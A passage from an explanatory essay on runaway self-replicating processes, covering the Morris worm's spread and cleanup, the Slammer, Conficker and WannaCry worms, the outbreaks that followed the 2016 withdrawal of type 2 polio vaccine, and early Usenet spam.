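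Whether that is a problem depends on how often copies arrive. If one copy reaches an infected machine each day, the machine gains one permanent extra copy a week, which does little harm. Shutting a computer down also killed every copy on it, and Morris knew that people usually did this every week or two, so the design would have worked at that rate. However, one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 the next morning. If each had delivered a copy, about 32 would have become permanent before anyone came to work.

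Even this calculation leaves out a feedback loop, because every extra copy also attacks other machines. Suppose that each copy makes seven successful deliveries an hour to machines that are already infected. On average one of the seven stays, so the number of copies doubles every hour:

| Hours after infection | Copies per machine, one in seven stays | Copies per machine, one in seventy stays |
|---|---|---|
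| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 36 | (machine has long since failed) | 31 |

A more cautious ratio would have postponed the overload by about a day. For weekly restarts to prevent it, Morris would have needed a ratio of about one in 1,200. Each copy in this example delivers seven new copies an hour, or 1,176 a week, and to keep the numbers steady, no more than one of those could stay. The delivery rate is invented, but any rule that lets a fixed share of copies stay has the same weakness. Doug McIlroy, a computer scientist and character witness at the trial, wrote in an email that Morris had realised "the folly of loosing an exponential, even with a tiny growth rate". McIlroy (2019) blamed the number of attacks, rather than the work of cracking passwords, for bringing the computers down.

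Programming errors made the overload worse. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, reports that if several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, all but one would fail to register and would then take no part in later checks. Overload could also defeat the check meant to prevent it, because a busy machine could answer too slowly for a new copy to detect the others, and the new copy would then stay. Even a copy that had lost the coin toss did not quit until it had collected lists of targets and tried a number of passwords. Spafford thought the immortal copies were probably the main cause of the trouble, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing flaws.

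The worm overloaded machines within hours. A Unix machine's load average, the number of programs waiting to run, shows how busy it is. On a machine linking two networks, it was normally below 10 at night. At the University of Utah it reached 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed at 68. The overload was lucky for the defenders, who noticed the worm only because of it. Computer experts told the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, that a slightly improved version might have stayed hidden for weeks and altered files.

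### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected, though most accounts put the number at about 6,000. On the Thursday evening, about a day after the release, two MIT staff members, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them, admit that the 10 per cent was "a pure guess". Journalists applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others reported that the worm had hit "at least" that many.

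This estimate rests on two guesses, the share of machines infected at MIT and the assumption that other places resembled it. The second is doubtful because the worm could infect only certain kinds of machine, and some sites had many more of them than others. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told the GAO that the true figure was between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 per cent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

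Reports from individual sites vary too much to settle the total number of infections. That Friday, someone at Stanford wrote that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If so, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, which would be hard to reconcile with the lower half of the Harvard range. Staff at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found copies of the worm on between a third and a half of them. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in 12 hours without infecting any machines. A few thousand infections in total is a reasonable estimate, and 6,000 is probably too high. The cost is even less certain, since the Harvard researcher's estimate ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

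### How university teams removed it

The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. It reached Stanford by nine and Berkeley an hour or two later. Some people who saw it early did not recognise it. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab thought it was a local program that had gone wrong, stopped it, and went out for dinner before working out what it was. Spafford found his own machines overloaded on Thursday morning, suspected a recurring hardware fault, and asked for a restart.

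Nobody was in charge of the response. The internet had more than 500 networks, each managing itself, and administrators telephoned or emailed people they knew. Just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, 13 hours after the worm's release, Keith Bostic at Berkeley published the first repair, which closed the hole in the mail program. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The worm arrived partly as source code and had to compile itself on each new machine, so renaming the compiler blocked it whichever hole it used.

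Staff at Purdue found that machines with the repaired mail program became infected again because the worm was also getting in through finger. At MIT's Statistics Center, people kept removing copies from their computers, but neighbouring machines reinfected them. Cleaning a machine helped only after they had made it immune.

On Thursday evening the Purdue team confirmed a simpler defence. The worm always tried to create a file called "sh" in a particular folder, so it could not start if an administrator had already put a folder of that name there. This took a single command, and the administrator did not need to know how the worm worked. Every copy needed to create the file, but the defence was not a choke point, because somebody still had to type the command on every machine.

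Meanwhile, teams at MIT and Berkeley reconstructed readable code from captured copies of the worm, partly to find out whether it was secretly destroying data. They found that it was not. The MIT team finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday and the Berkeley team four hours later. The GAO reports that the worm had gone from most sites by Friday evening, about two days after its release. Traffic was nearly normal by the following Tuesday. Network monitors kept recording attempts by surviving copies until early December, and some sites stayed off the internet for more than three weeks because they no longer trusted their systems.

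Disconnecting from the network reliably kept the worm out, but it also cut sites off from the instructions for removing it. Many sites switched off only their mail, which was worse because the worm could still get in by other routes. Administrators at those sites, and at others that relied on them to pass messages on, missed the warnings. A message that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that night. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, which is one reason they could work together.

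The worm also led the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to give people somewhere to report such emergencies. It founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University after an unrelated break-in at the end of November. The team was not responsible for the whole internet, and Spafford worried that separate teams for separate networks might find it hard to coordinate.

### The warning that came too late

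Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists. He wrote that a virus might be loose on the internet and gave three steps for stopping it, including repairing or switching off the finger program.

The defenders badly needed this information. A Berkeley programmer worked out the finger attack at about eight that morning, but his colleagues didn't read his email until the crisis was over. Other researchers' description of the attack reached a wide audience only that evening, about 16 hours after Sudduth's message. If Sudduth's warning had arrived promptly, administrators could have closed both main holes before most of them started work on Thursday.

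Sudduth's message instead got stuck at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write of a 20-hour delay there, but the time stamps they print imply about 47 hours. The message reached their machines at MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, more than 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, when most sites had already removed the worm. The worm had helped delay the message, because overloaded machines and precautionary shutdowns slowed the mail.

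Even prompt delivery might not have been enough. The message came from a false address and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax. Administrators were already unsure which repairs to trust, and they could easily have ignored an anonymous message sent at four in the morning telling them to alter their systems. Sudduth explained two days later that he hadn't wanted to answer questions about how he knew. Morris could have made the warning more credible by signing it, but that would have identified him. People who start a runaway process often understand it best, and fear of punishment gives them a reason to keep quiet.

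### The verdict on intent

In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The relevant provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000 by damaging information or preventing its use. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access.

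The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 1991. The 1984 version of the law had stated the required state of mind twice, once for entering the computer and again for the harm, and Congress kept only the first when it rewrote the provision in 1986. The judges concluded from this change that prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended to break in, but not that he intended to do damage. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts at several universities on the network. The court answered that he had used the mail and finger programs to break in, not for their intended purposes, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

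The court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cornell's commission had judged him by a different standard and found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*.

Under this ruling, a person who starts a runaway process can be guilty of a crime without intending the result, but only if they deliberately broke into a computer. The same law would not have applied to someone whose program overloaded the network using only computers it was allowed to use, however careless that person had been.

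### Three ways to stop a worm

People removed nearly all of the Morris worm within days, which was unusual. Stopping a worm can mean several things, and later outbreaks showed that defenders may achieve one of them without the others.

| Aim | What defenders achieve | What they may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the spread | The worm infects no new machines | Existing copies, and any damage they have done |
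| Disabling control | The operators can no longer send the copies instructions | Copies that are still running and may still spread |
| Removing every copy | The worm no longer runs anywhere | The weaknesses that let it in, unless owners repair them |

Morris had given his worm no way to receive orders, so there was no control channel to disable, and he could not have told the worm to stop even when he wanted to. An operator who can send orders can tell a worm to stop, but can also use it to do more harm. Only the last aim in the table amounts to shutting a worm down, and it is usually the slowest to achieve because it depends on the owner of every infected machine.

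### Slammer: too fast for anyone

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer began infecting computers running Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. Slammer carried no instructions to damage files, but its traffic clogged networks, put cash machines out of service and caused airlines to cancel flights.

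The worm was so fast because the whole program fitted into a single 404-byte packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine sent these packets to random addresses as quickly as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The Morris worm, by contrast, had to contact each target, transfer several files and compile them.

Slammer would need a little over 16 doublings to spread from one machine to 75,000, or about two minutes and 20 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling. In practice, growth slowed after the first minute or so because the worm's own traffic was filling the available connections. A defender who noticed Slammer at once and acted within five minutes would still have been too late to protect most of the machines, and a 13-hour response like Berkeley's, impressive in 1988, would not have reduced the spread.

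Preparation could have worked. Microsoft had published a patch six months before Slammer, and computers with the patch were safe. Automatic filters could also react in seconds, if somebody had decided beforehand what to block and accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate traffic. Network operators filtered out Slammer's packets over the following hours, which relieved the congestion. Restarting a computer removed the worm, which existed only in working memory, but the owner had to install the patch before reconnecting or the computer would soon be reinfected.

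### Conficker: cut off but not cleaned up

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Its makers wanted to control the infected machines and designed it to be hard to cut off. Each copy used the date to calculate a new list of 250 internet domain names every day and tried to contact them, because defenders could easily have blocked a single fixed address. The operators could send new instructions by registering any one of the names, so defenders had to block them all.

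Defenders took Conficker apart and calculated in advance the lists of domain names it would generate each day. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which used these lists to register or block the names before the worm's operators could use them. A new version that March increased the list to 50,000 names a day, under more than a hundred domain endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. The group then had to persuade registries around the world to help, and largely succeeded.

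The operators still had some control, because the same version let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009 they used this route to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. But they never made much use of the network, which was then one of the largest networks of hijacked computers in the world, and they eventually abandoned it. In its own review, published in 2011, the group said its greatest success was keeping the operators from controlling the network and its greatest failure was in cleaning the infected machines.

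Defenders had good information about where those machines were, because the copies kept contacting domains that the group now owned. They could not use that contact to make the worm delete itself, because Conficker accepted only instructions signed with its makers' secret key. Altering strangers' computers without permission would also have raised legal problems. Defenders could still warn the owners, usually through their internet providers, but many owners had little reason to act because the worm did not noticeably harm them. Some providers may have thought a network without an operator was not worth spending money on.

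Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the working group took over the domains. They compared 62 countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version that was especially vulnerable. In 2019, the journalist Mark Bowden wrote in the New York Times that about 500,000 machines were still infected. Such counts are approximate because they are based on internet addresses, which several computers can share and one computer can change.

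An abandoned copy of Conficker is still a security concern, because it shows that the machine lacks basic fixes. The 2015 study found that some of the same computers also carried GameOver Zeus, a newer criminal program. The working group had made Conficker much less dangerous within months, but copies remained for years after its operators lost interest in them.

### WannaCry: one domain name

WannaCry began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it entered and demanded $300 or more in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread between machines using a method of attacking Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had leaked a month earlier. Microsoft had released a fix in March. The worm hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The British and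 American governments later blamed North Korea.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about $11, as he routinely did with such domains, because owning one lets researchers count the infected machines that contact it. He didn't know that the worm was programmed to stop if the domain answered. Once it did, about seven hours after the attack began, new copies stopped spreading.

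Nobody has established why the worm's makers included this check. Hutchins suggested that it was a clumsy way to avoid study. Researchers often run suspicious programs on isolated computers that simulate a reply from every domain, so a reply from a nonsense name would be a sign that the worm was being studied. The check let one person stop WannaCry from a single point, even on machines whose owners did nothing. This was largely luck, since the makers could have left the check out, and modified versions without a working one soon appeared.

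Registering the domain halted most of the spread but did not unlock any files. It also did not protect computers that could not reach the domain, for instance because their organisation's network blocked direct internet access. A hospital that disconnected as a precaution could make the same mistake as the sites that disconnected in 1988, because a copy of the worm on an isolated machine could not reach the domain and so would not stop.

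The domain also had to stay online. Within days, attackers tried to overwhelm it with traffic, apparently hoping to restart the worm. Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, kept it running, and in December 2018 reported that more than 600,000 internet addresses had contacted it in a single week. Many of the copies of the worm at those addresses were dormant only because they could still reach the domain. In August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins registered it, a variant of WannaCry reached the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan through a newly installed machine and stopped production at several of its factories.

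## The polio vaccine virus that began to spread

A biological virus changes as it multiplies, whereas a computer worm stays the same unless a person rewrites it. The oral polio vaccine contains live virus. Where too few children have had the vaccine, that virus has spread from person to person, regained the ability to paralyse, and caused outbreaks of polio. In 2016, 155 countries and territories tried to remove most of this risk by withdrawing one component of the vaccine at the same time. Molodecky and Sutter found in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024) that outbreaks of virus descended from that component paralysed more than 3,300 children over the next eight years.

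### How the live vaccine works

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through traces of faeces on hands and in water. Most infected people never notice it, but in a small minority the virus reaches the nervous system and causes permanent paralysis. The virus comes in three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others.

The oral vaccine is given as drops containing weakened virus. The virus multiplies in the child's intestine, normally without doing harm, and the child becomes immune both in the blood and in the lining of the gut. Immunity in the gut makes the child less likely to catch the virus later and pass it on. For some weeks the child also sheds vaccine virus, which can infect and immunise siblings and neighbours who never had a dose.

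The alternative is an injected vaccine made from killed virus. It protects against paralysis and cannot spread or mutate, but it gives much weaker immunity in the gut, so a vaccinated child can still pass the virus to others. It also costs more and requires someone trained to give injections.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, began work in 1988 and relied on the oral vaccine. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses* (Jorba, Diop and colleagues, 2017) credits that vaccine with reducing polio cases worldwide by more than 99.99 per cent. The vaccine was so effective partly because the virus in it could spread.

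### How the virus regains the ability to paralyse

Poliovirus cannot correct errors when it copies its genes, so new mutations appear constantly. Only a few mutations keep the vaccine strains weak, and a virus that loses them multiplies better. The vaccine virus can also swap genetic material with related viruses in the gut. These changes matter little in a well-vaccinated community, because the virus soon runs out of people to infect.

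Outbreaks start when a vaccination campaign misses many of a district's children. Vaccinated children shed the vaccine virus and infect unvaccinated ones, who infect more. The chain can continue for months as long as the reproduction number *R* stays above 1. The virus usually loses its weakening mutations early on, and then spreads and paralyses as readily as wild poliovirus. Health workers call this virus circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

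Laboratories can estimate how long such a virus has been spreading from the genetic changes it has accumulated. According to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, one stretch of its genome gains about ten changes a year. A type 2 virus counts as vaccine-derived once six letters in that stretch differ from the vaccine strain, which takes roughly seven months. When a laboratory first identified an outbreak in the Philippines in June 2019, the virus had 64 changes, and researchers estimated that it had been spreading since March 2014.

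An outbreak can stay hidden for years because only about one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis. On average, some 2,000 people have caught the virus by the time the first child is paralysed. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak sooner, but many districts have no testing sites.

Such outbreaks were rare when most children had immunity. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* gives a rate of about one outbreak per 500 million people vaccinated. Even without an outbreak, the vaccine paralyses one or two people per million.

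### The plan to withdraw type 2

By 2015 the case for withdrawing the type 2 component looked strong. Nobody had found a naturally occurring case of wild type 2 polio since 1999, and an international commission certified the type eradicated that year. The type 2 component then protected children only against viruses descended from the vaccine. Yet it accounted for more than 97 per cent of the 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived virus since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). GPEI's *OPV Cessation* says the component directly caused about 200 further cases of paralysis a year.

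The plan was to replace the three-type vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3, and to add at least one injected dose that covered all three. Every country had to switch at once, because vaccine virus from a country still using type 2 could have spread to neighbouring countries where newborns no longer received type 2 protection in the gut. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* puts previous use of the three-type vaccine at about two billion doses a year. Countries made the switch in April and May 2016, nearly all within the planned two weeks.

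Planners knew that some vaccine-derived virus would survive. They expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each later year, and they kept a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine to deal with them. An early plan called for 750 million doses, but they settled for 519 million. The forecast was right about outbreaks seeded before the withdrawal, but it went wrong because it assumed that health workers would stop each outbreak and that stopping one would not start others.

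Several of the programme's own conditions were also unmet when the withdrawal went ahead:

| Condition | Situation in April 2016 |
|---|---|
| Every country gives at least one injected dose | The programme had secured only about half the vaccine it needed, and 20 countries started late |
| No persistent type 2 outbreak | Known outbreaks had ended, except one in Borno, Nigeria, but virus was spreading undetected elsewhere, including Somalia, Syria and the Philippines |
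| High immunity to type 2 everywhere | National averages looked good but hid districts with many unprotected children |
| Routine vaccination improves by 10 per cent a year in the highest-risk countries | The programme missed this target |

The advisers' rule on outbreaks was weaker than it looked because it depended on detecting them. WHO (2015) describes the trigger for setting a date as at least six months without any persistent type 2 outbreak, but a virus that paralyses one in 2,000 of the people it infects may go undetected for that long where surveillance is poor.

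### Two good years, then a surge

The withdrawal seemed to work at first. Only four countries had type 2 outbreaks in the first two years, and Syria and Pakistan ended theirs quickly. Roland Sutter, then in WHO's polio department, wrote an article about it titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. But health workers failed to stop the early outbreaks in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and the virus spread to neighbouring countries.

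| Year after the withdrawal | Children paralysed by type 2 outbreaks | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (May 2018 to April 2019) | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

Sutter later reached a very different conclusion. In 2023 GPEI commissioned him and Natalia Molodecky to evaluate the withdrawal from outside the programme, and they wrote that "the switch was a failure." In an April 2024 draft, published by GPEI (2024), they had called it "an unqualified failure". In the six years before the withdrawal, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. By May 2024 the virus had infected people or turned up in sewage in 53 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion fighting outbreaks.

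The evaluation blames the programme's inability to stop outbreaks more than the decision to withdraw the old vaccine. It also criticises GPEI's leaders for recognising the problem too late. They had not defined failure in advance, had no alternative plan, and held no formal review in the second or third year, when immunity left over from that vaccine would still have helped. Pakistan's record supports this diagnosis, which matters because Sutter had worked on the policy and readers might suspect him of defending it by blaming its execution. Pakistan ended type 2 outbreaks twice, the second time when few of its children were immune. Its vaccination teams were still in practice because they were also fighting wild polio.

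### Fighting outbreaks with the same virus

To stop an outbreak, health workers had to restore immunity in the gut, and only the live vaccine did that well. Using it brought type 2 vaccine virus back to the places where it was most likely to spread. A thorough campaign leaves the virus with too few people to infect, but a patchy one may slow the existing outbreak while starting another among the children it misses, which then requires more vaccine.

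In the DRC, laboratories identified 26 separate vaccine-derived strains in the eight years after the withdrawal, 22 of which came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. Health workers stopped about 70 per cent of the 26, but new ones kept appearing. All 14 strains that emerged in Nigeria came from vaccine used there. Twelve of them died out, but one that emerged in July 2020 paralysed more than 760 children in 15 countries.

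The risk also depends heavily on the place. The DRC used about 259 million doses of type 2 vaccine after the withdrawal, and one new strain emerged there for every 12 million doses. Nigeria used more than 1.1 billion doses, and about one strain emerged there for every 80 million. Both rates are rough, partly because some strains came from doses given before the withdrawal. Still, they are far higher than the estimate from when type 2 immunity was common, which was one outbreak per 500 million people vaccinated.

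Fear of seeding new outbreaks and a shortage of vaccine weakened the response. Vaccine was short because manufacturers had stopped making the type 2 component under strict rules for containing the virus. The original guidelines called for at least five rounds of vaccination, each reaching at least two million people. By mid-2017 GPEI had halved both numbers and dropped the injected vaccine from outbreak campaigns. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but health workers used about 110 million doses in each year. In the fourth year, 42 per cent of detections were in places that the country's recent campaigns had not covered. For 44 per cent, the next campaign began more than three months after the programme's headquarters heard of the virus.

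Smaller campaigns were a reasonable response to the risk from each dose, but they did not cover the edges of an outbreak. They reduced the number of places where the vaccine could start new outbreaks while allowing existing ones to grow.

In Egypt, more than 95 per cent of children had routine vaccinations, including the injected polio vaccine, when type 2 virus arrived in 2020. The virus spread for about two years, and some outbreak vaccination campaigns there seeded new strains, but nobody was paralysed. The injected vaccine prevented paralysis while health workers tried to stop the spread. Countries with weak clinics could not easily copy Egypt's approach.

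### The more stable vaccine

Scientists designed a new version of the type 2 vaccine, called nOPV2, to be less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. They altered the part of the genome that contains the weakening mutations, so that the virus would need more changes to undo them. Countries began using it in March 2021.

The new vaccine made matters worse before it was available. Officials had heard that the old vaccine was risky and a better one was coming, so many postponed their campaigns. Supplies then ran short, which caused further delays while the virus spread.

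nOPV2 still seeds new strains. By 15 May 2024, investigators had traced at least 15 of them, in ten countries, to the vaccine, and those strains had paralysed 94 children. That is a small share of all cases since 2021, most of which came from strains that were already spreading. The count alone does not show how much safer nOPV2 is per dose, because the count also depends on how many doses countries used and how many children were already immune. Molodecky and Sutter expect some reversion in any live polio vaccine, however stable its design. They nevertheless recommend adding nOPV2 to routine vaccination in the highest-risk places before the next withdrawal, which would partly reverse the 2016 decision.

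Supply has since improved. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) reports that WHO approved a second manufacturer, India's Biological E, in February 2026, with an expected output of 600 million doses a year.

Cases have fallen well below their peak, though counts for an unfinished year are unreliable. *Polio update from around the world* (2025), a fact sheet based on WHO's weekly reports, gives 129 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived virus of all types by 26 August 2025, compared with 146 at the same point in 2024. But the total for the whole of 2024 was 463. PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists 66 cases worldwide in the early part of 2026, compared with 70 in the same period of 2025. Thousands of reports of sudden paralysis were still awaiting a final diagnosis.

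Africa, where most of the cases since 2016 occurred, has made clearer progress. Paul (2026), in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*, reports 183 detections of poliovirus there between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024. Independent assessors concluded that type 2 had stopped spreading in Burundi, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, the Republic of Congo and Uganda. But ten years after the withdrawal, 133 of the 183 detections were still vaccine-derived type 2. Types 1 and 3, which the current routine vaccine still contains, have increased recently.

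### What the vaccine prevented

The live vaccine prevented far more harm than vaccine-derived virus has caused. Molodecky and Sutter credit GPEI, supported by routine vaccination, with keeping more than 20 million children from paralysis. They estimate that the three-type vaccine directly caused 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year. Even 400 a year from 1988 to 2024 would total about 14,000 cases, and outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus add several thousand. On these figures, the programme prevented roughly a thousand cases for each one the vaccine caused.

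This comparison is with a world without GPEI, so it does not show whether a given country should use the live vaccine now. Where nearly every child gets the injected vaccine and sanitation is good, the live vaccine adds risk for little benefit, and many rich countries have stopped using it. The choice is harder where wild virus still spreads. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases of wild type 1 in Afghanistan by 23 October 2026, double the total for all of 2025.

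The withdrawal also prevented some paralysis. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* estimates that removing type 2, together with adding the injected dose, prevented 150 to 300 cases a year of paralysis caused directly by the vaccine. Over eight years that would be 1,200 to 2,400 cases. Outbreaks at their earlier rate of about 50 cases a year would have paralysed some 400 children in that time, so the increase is about 2,900. The withdrawal therefore probably left more children paralysed than it spared, but the difference is much smaller than the tenfold rise in outbreak cases suggests. The true difference may be somewhat larger than this estimate, because outbreak campaigns exposed children to type 2 vaccine again.

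### Withdrawing something that copies itself

Recalling the vaccine did not stop the vaccine virus that was already spreading between people. Inspectors found many leftover vials, and most countries checked fewer than 30 per cent of their clinics, but only one outbreak, in Pakistan in 2019, may have begun with old stock. The virus already spreading, and the vaccine virus that health workers later released to fight it, did far more damage than the leftover vials.

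The withdrawal also reduced children's immunity to type 2 over time. If 75 per cent of children under five are immune at the withdrawal, and each year a fifth of them turn five and are replaced by unprotected newborns, the immune share falls to 60 per cent after one year and 15 per cent after four. If *R* would be 3 with nobody immune, the virus can spread once that share drops below two thirds, which happens in under seven months. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the injected vaccine and outbreak campaigns, but the evaluation also found more than 80 per cent of children susceptible by about the fourth year. Leftover poliovirus thus became more of a threat as children were born, unlike Conficker's leftover copies, which became less of a threat as people replaced old computers.

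Poliovirus spread far more slowly than Slammer, which reached most of its targets in ten minutes, and speed was not the main obstacle to stopping it. The programme had two or three years in which a few thorough campaigns might have been enough, but delays in testing samples, approving vaccine and paying vaccinators used up much of that time.

Before vaccine types 1 and 3 are eventually withdrawn, Molodecky and Sutter would require health workers to end every persistent outbreak and prove that they can end new ones within six months. Low-risk regions could stop using them first, and manufacturers would keep making outbreak vaccine for more than five years so that countries could reverse the decision. A mistake would do more harm with type 1 than with type 2, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2.

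Some of the difficulty is specific to biology. A released agent evolves if its copies differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. Poliovirus does all three on its own, whereas a worm normally makes exact copies, and people wrote the modified versions of WannaCry. A software patch also does not spread by itself or turn into a new worm, while the vaccine virus can spread and cause outbreaks. Manufacturers can install a patch on every new computer before selling it, but health workers have to reach each newborn child separately.

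## Spam

Unlike poliovirus, most spam does not copy itself. People send it because it is profitable, and when one sender stops, others continue. But the word "spam" came to be used for mass posting partly because of a program that accidentally ran out of control.

### A program that reacted to its own messages

In March 1993 Richard Depew, a computer user in Ohio, tested a program for removing unwanted posts from Usenet, a worldwide collection of message boards called newsgroups. *Netnews* (Bellovin, 2023) describes Usenet as arguably the first social network. It had no central computer, and each server passed new posts on to its neighbours. To withdraw a post, someone sent out another message, called a cancel, with an instruction for the servers to delete it.

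Some newsgroups had a moderator who approved every post before it appeared. Depew suggested letting posts appear immediately and having a moderator cancel any that broke the rules. As Brad Templeton recounts in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, the idea was controversial because it reminded people of censorship. Depew's program, Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation (ARMM), was meant to cancel posts from sites that let people write anonymously.

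According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, ARMM's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. It therefore responded to its own message, then to that response, and so on, until it had posted about 200 messages to the newsgroup where people discussed how to run Usenet. Each message also added text to the previous one's subject line and other headers, which eventually filled several screens. The Jargon File dates the accident to the night of 30 March, and Templeton to 31 March.

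If each message triggered exactly one more, the reproduction number *R* was 1, and the number of messages grew steadily instead of exponentially. The amount of text grew faster. If each message added one line to the headers it copied, the 200th message would carry 200 extra lines and the whole series would carry 20,100, about a hundred times as many as if each message had carried only one. Depew could have prevented almost all of this by making ARMM ignore its own messages or stop after posting ten.

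Usenet user Joel Furr called the flood "spam" that day. Players of text-based online games already used the word for flooding a chat with junk, after a Monty Python sketch in which Vikings drown out the conversation by singing about Spam, the tinned meat. Depew soon apologised and used the word himself. He had never wanted the flood, and he could end it by stopping a single program that he was running.

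### The green card advertisement

A year later, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Arizona, flooded Usenet on purpose. They were looking for clients who wanted help with the US government's "green card" lottery, which awards residence permits. According to Today I Found Out's *This Day in History* (2012), they used a short program on 12 April 1994 to post their advertisement to more than 5,500 newsgroups in about 90 minutes, or about one per second.

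Usenet had a way to post one message to several newsgroups so that each reader saw it only once. The lawyers posted separate copies instead, so someone who followed twenty newsgroups saw the advertisement twenty times. Readers sent so many complaints to the lawyers' internet provider that its mail servers kept crashing for two days, and the provider closed their account. Other providers also refused to serve them. Techdirt quotes a notice from one such provider: "We do not choose to be the provider that will carry his messages."

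The lawyers had no regrets. History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"* repeats their claim that the advertisement cost pennies and brought in 1,000 clients and $100,000. Nobody seems to have checked these figures. The lawyers had a reason to exaggerate, since they were starting a company to post advertisements for others and writing a book on getting rich online.

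In June they posted another advertisement to 1,000 newsgroups. This time the programmer Arnt Gulbrandsen had written software that found the copies and cancelled them within minutes. Other volunteers did the same, although cancelling someone else's post had until then been a serious breach of manners. The best known was an anonymous volunteer called Cancelmoose, who announced each round of cancellations publicly and answered criticism. The Jargon File reports that Cancelmoose won almost unanimous support in the newsgroups that discussed such abuse.

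Templeton notes the irony that people brought Usenet spam under control by applying Depew's idea with better software engineering. But spam had already done the newsgroups a lot of harm and was moving to email. Spammers collected addresses from Usenet posts, so many people disguised their addresses or stopped posting. Cancelling messages did not work for email, because outsiders cannot cancel a message that has reached someone's mailbox.

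### How one sale in 12 million can be enough

Spam only partly fits the definition of an unintended runaway process, because spammers send it on purpose. But no spammer intends the total volume, and none could end it alone. A spammer who quits leaves more customers for the others. Spam is a real example of what Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility.

The incentive to send spam comes from a simple calculation. A mailing makes money if

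*r* × *m* > *c*

where *r* is the share of messages that lead to a sale, *m* is the sender's profit on each sale before the cost of sending, and *c* is the cost of sending one message. An advertiser who sends paper letters at 25 cents each and makes $50 per sale needs one sale for every 200 letters. A spammer who pays $80 to send a million emails, roughly the going rate in 2008, needs only one sale for every 625,000.

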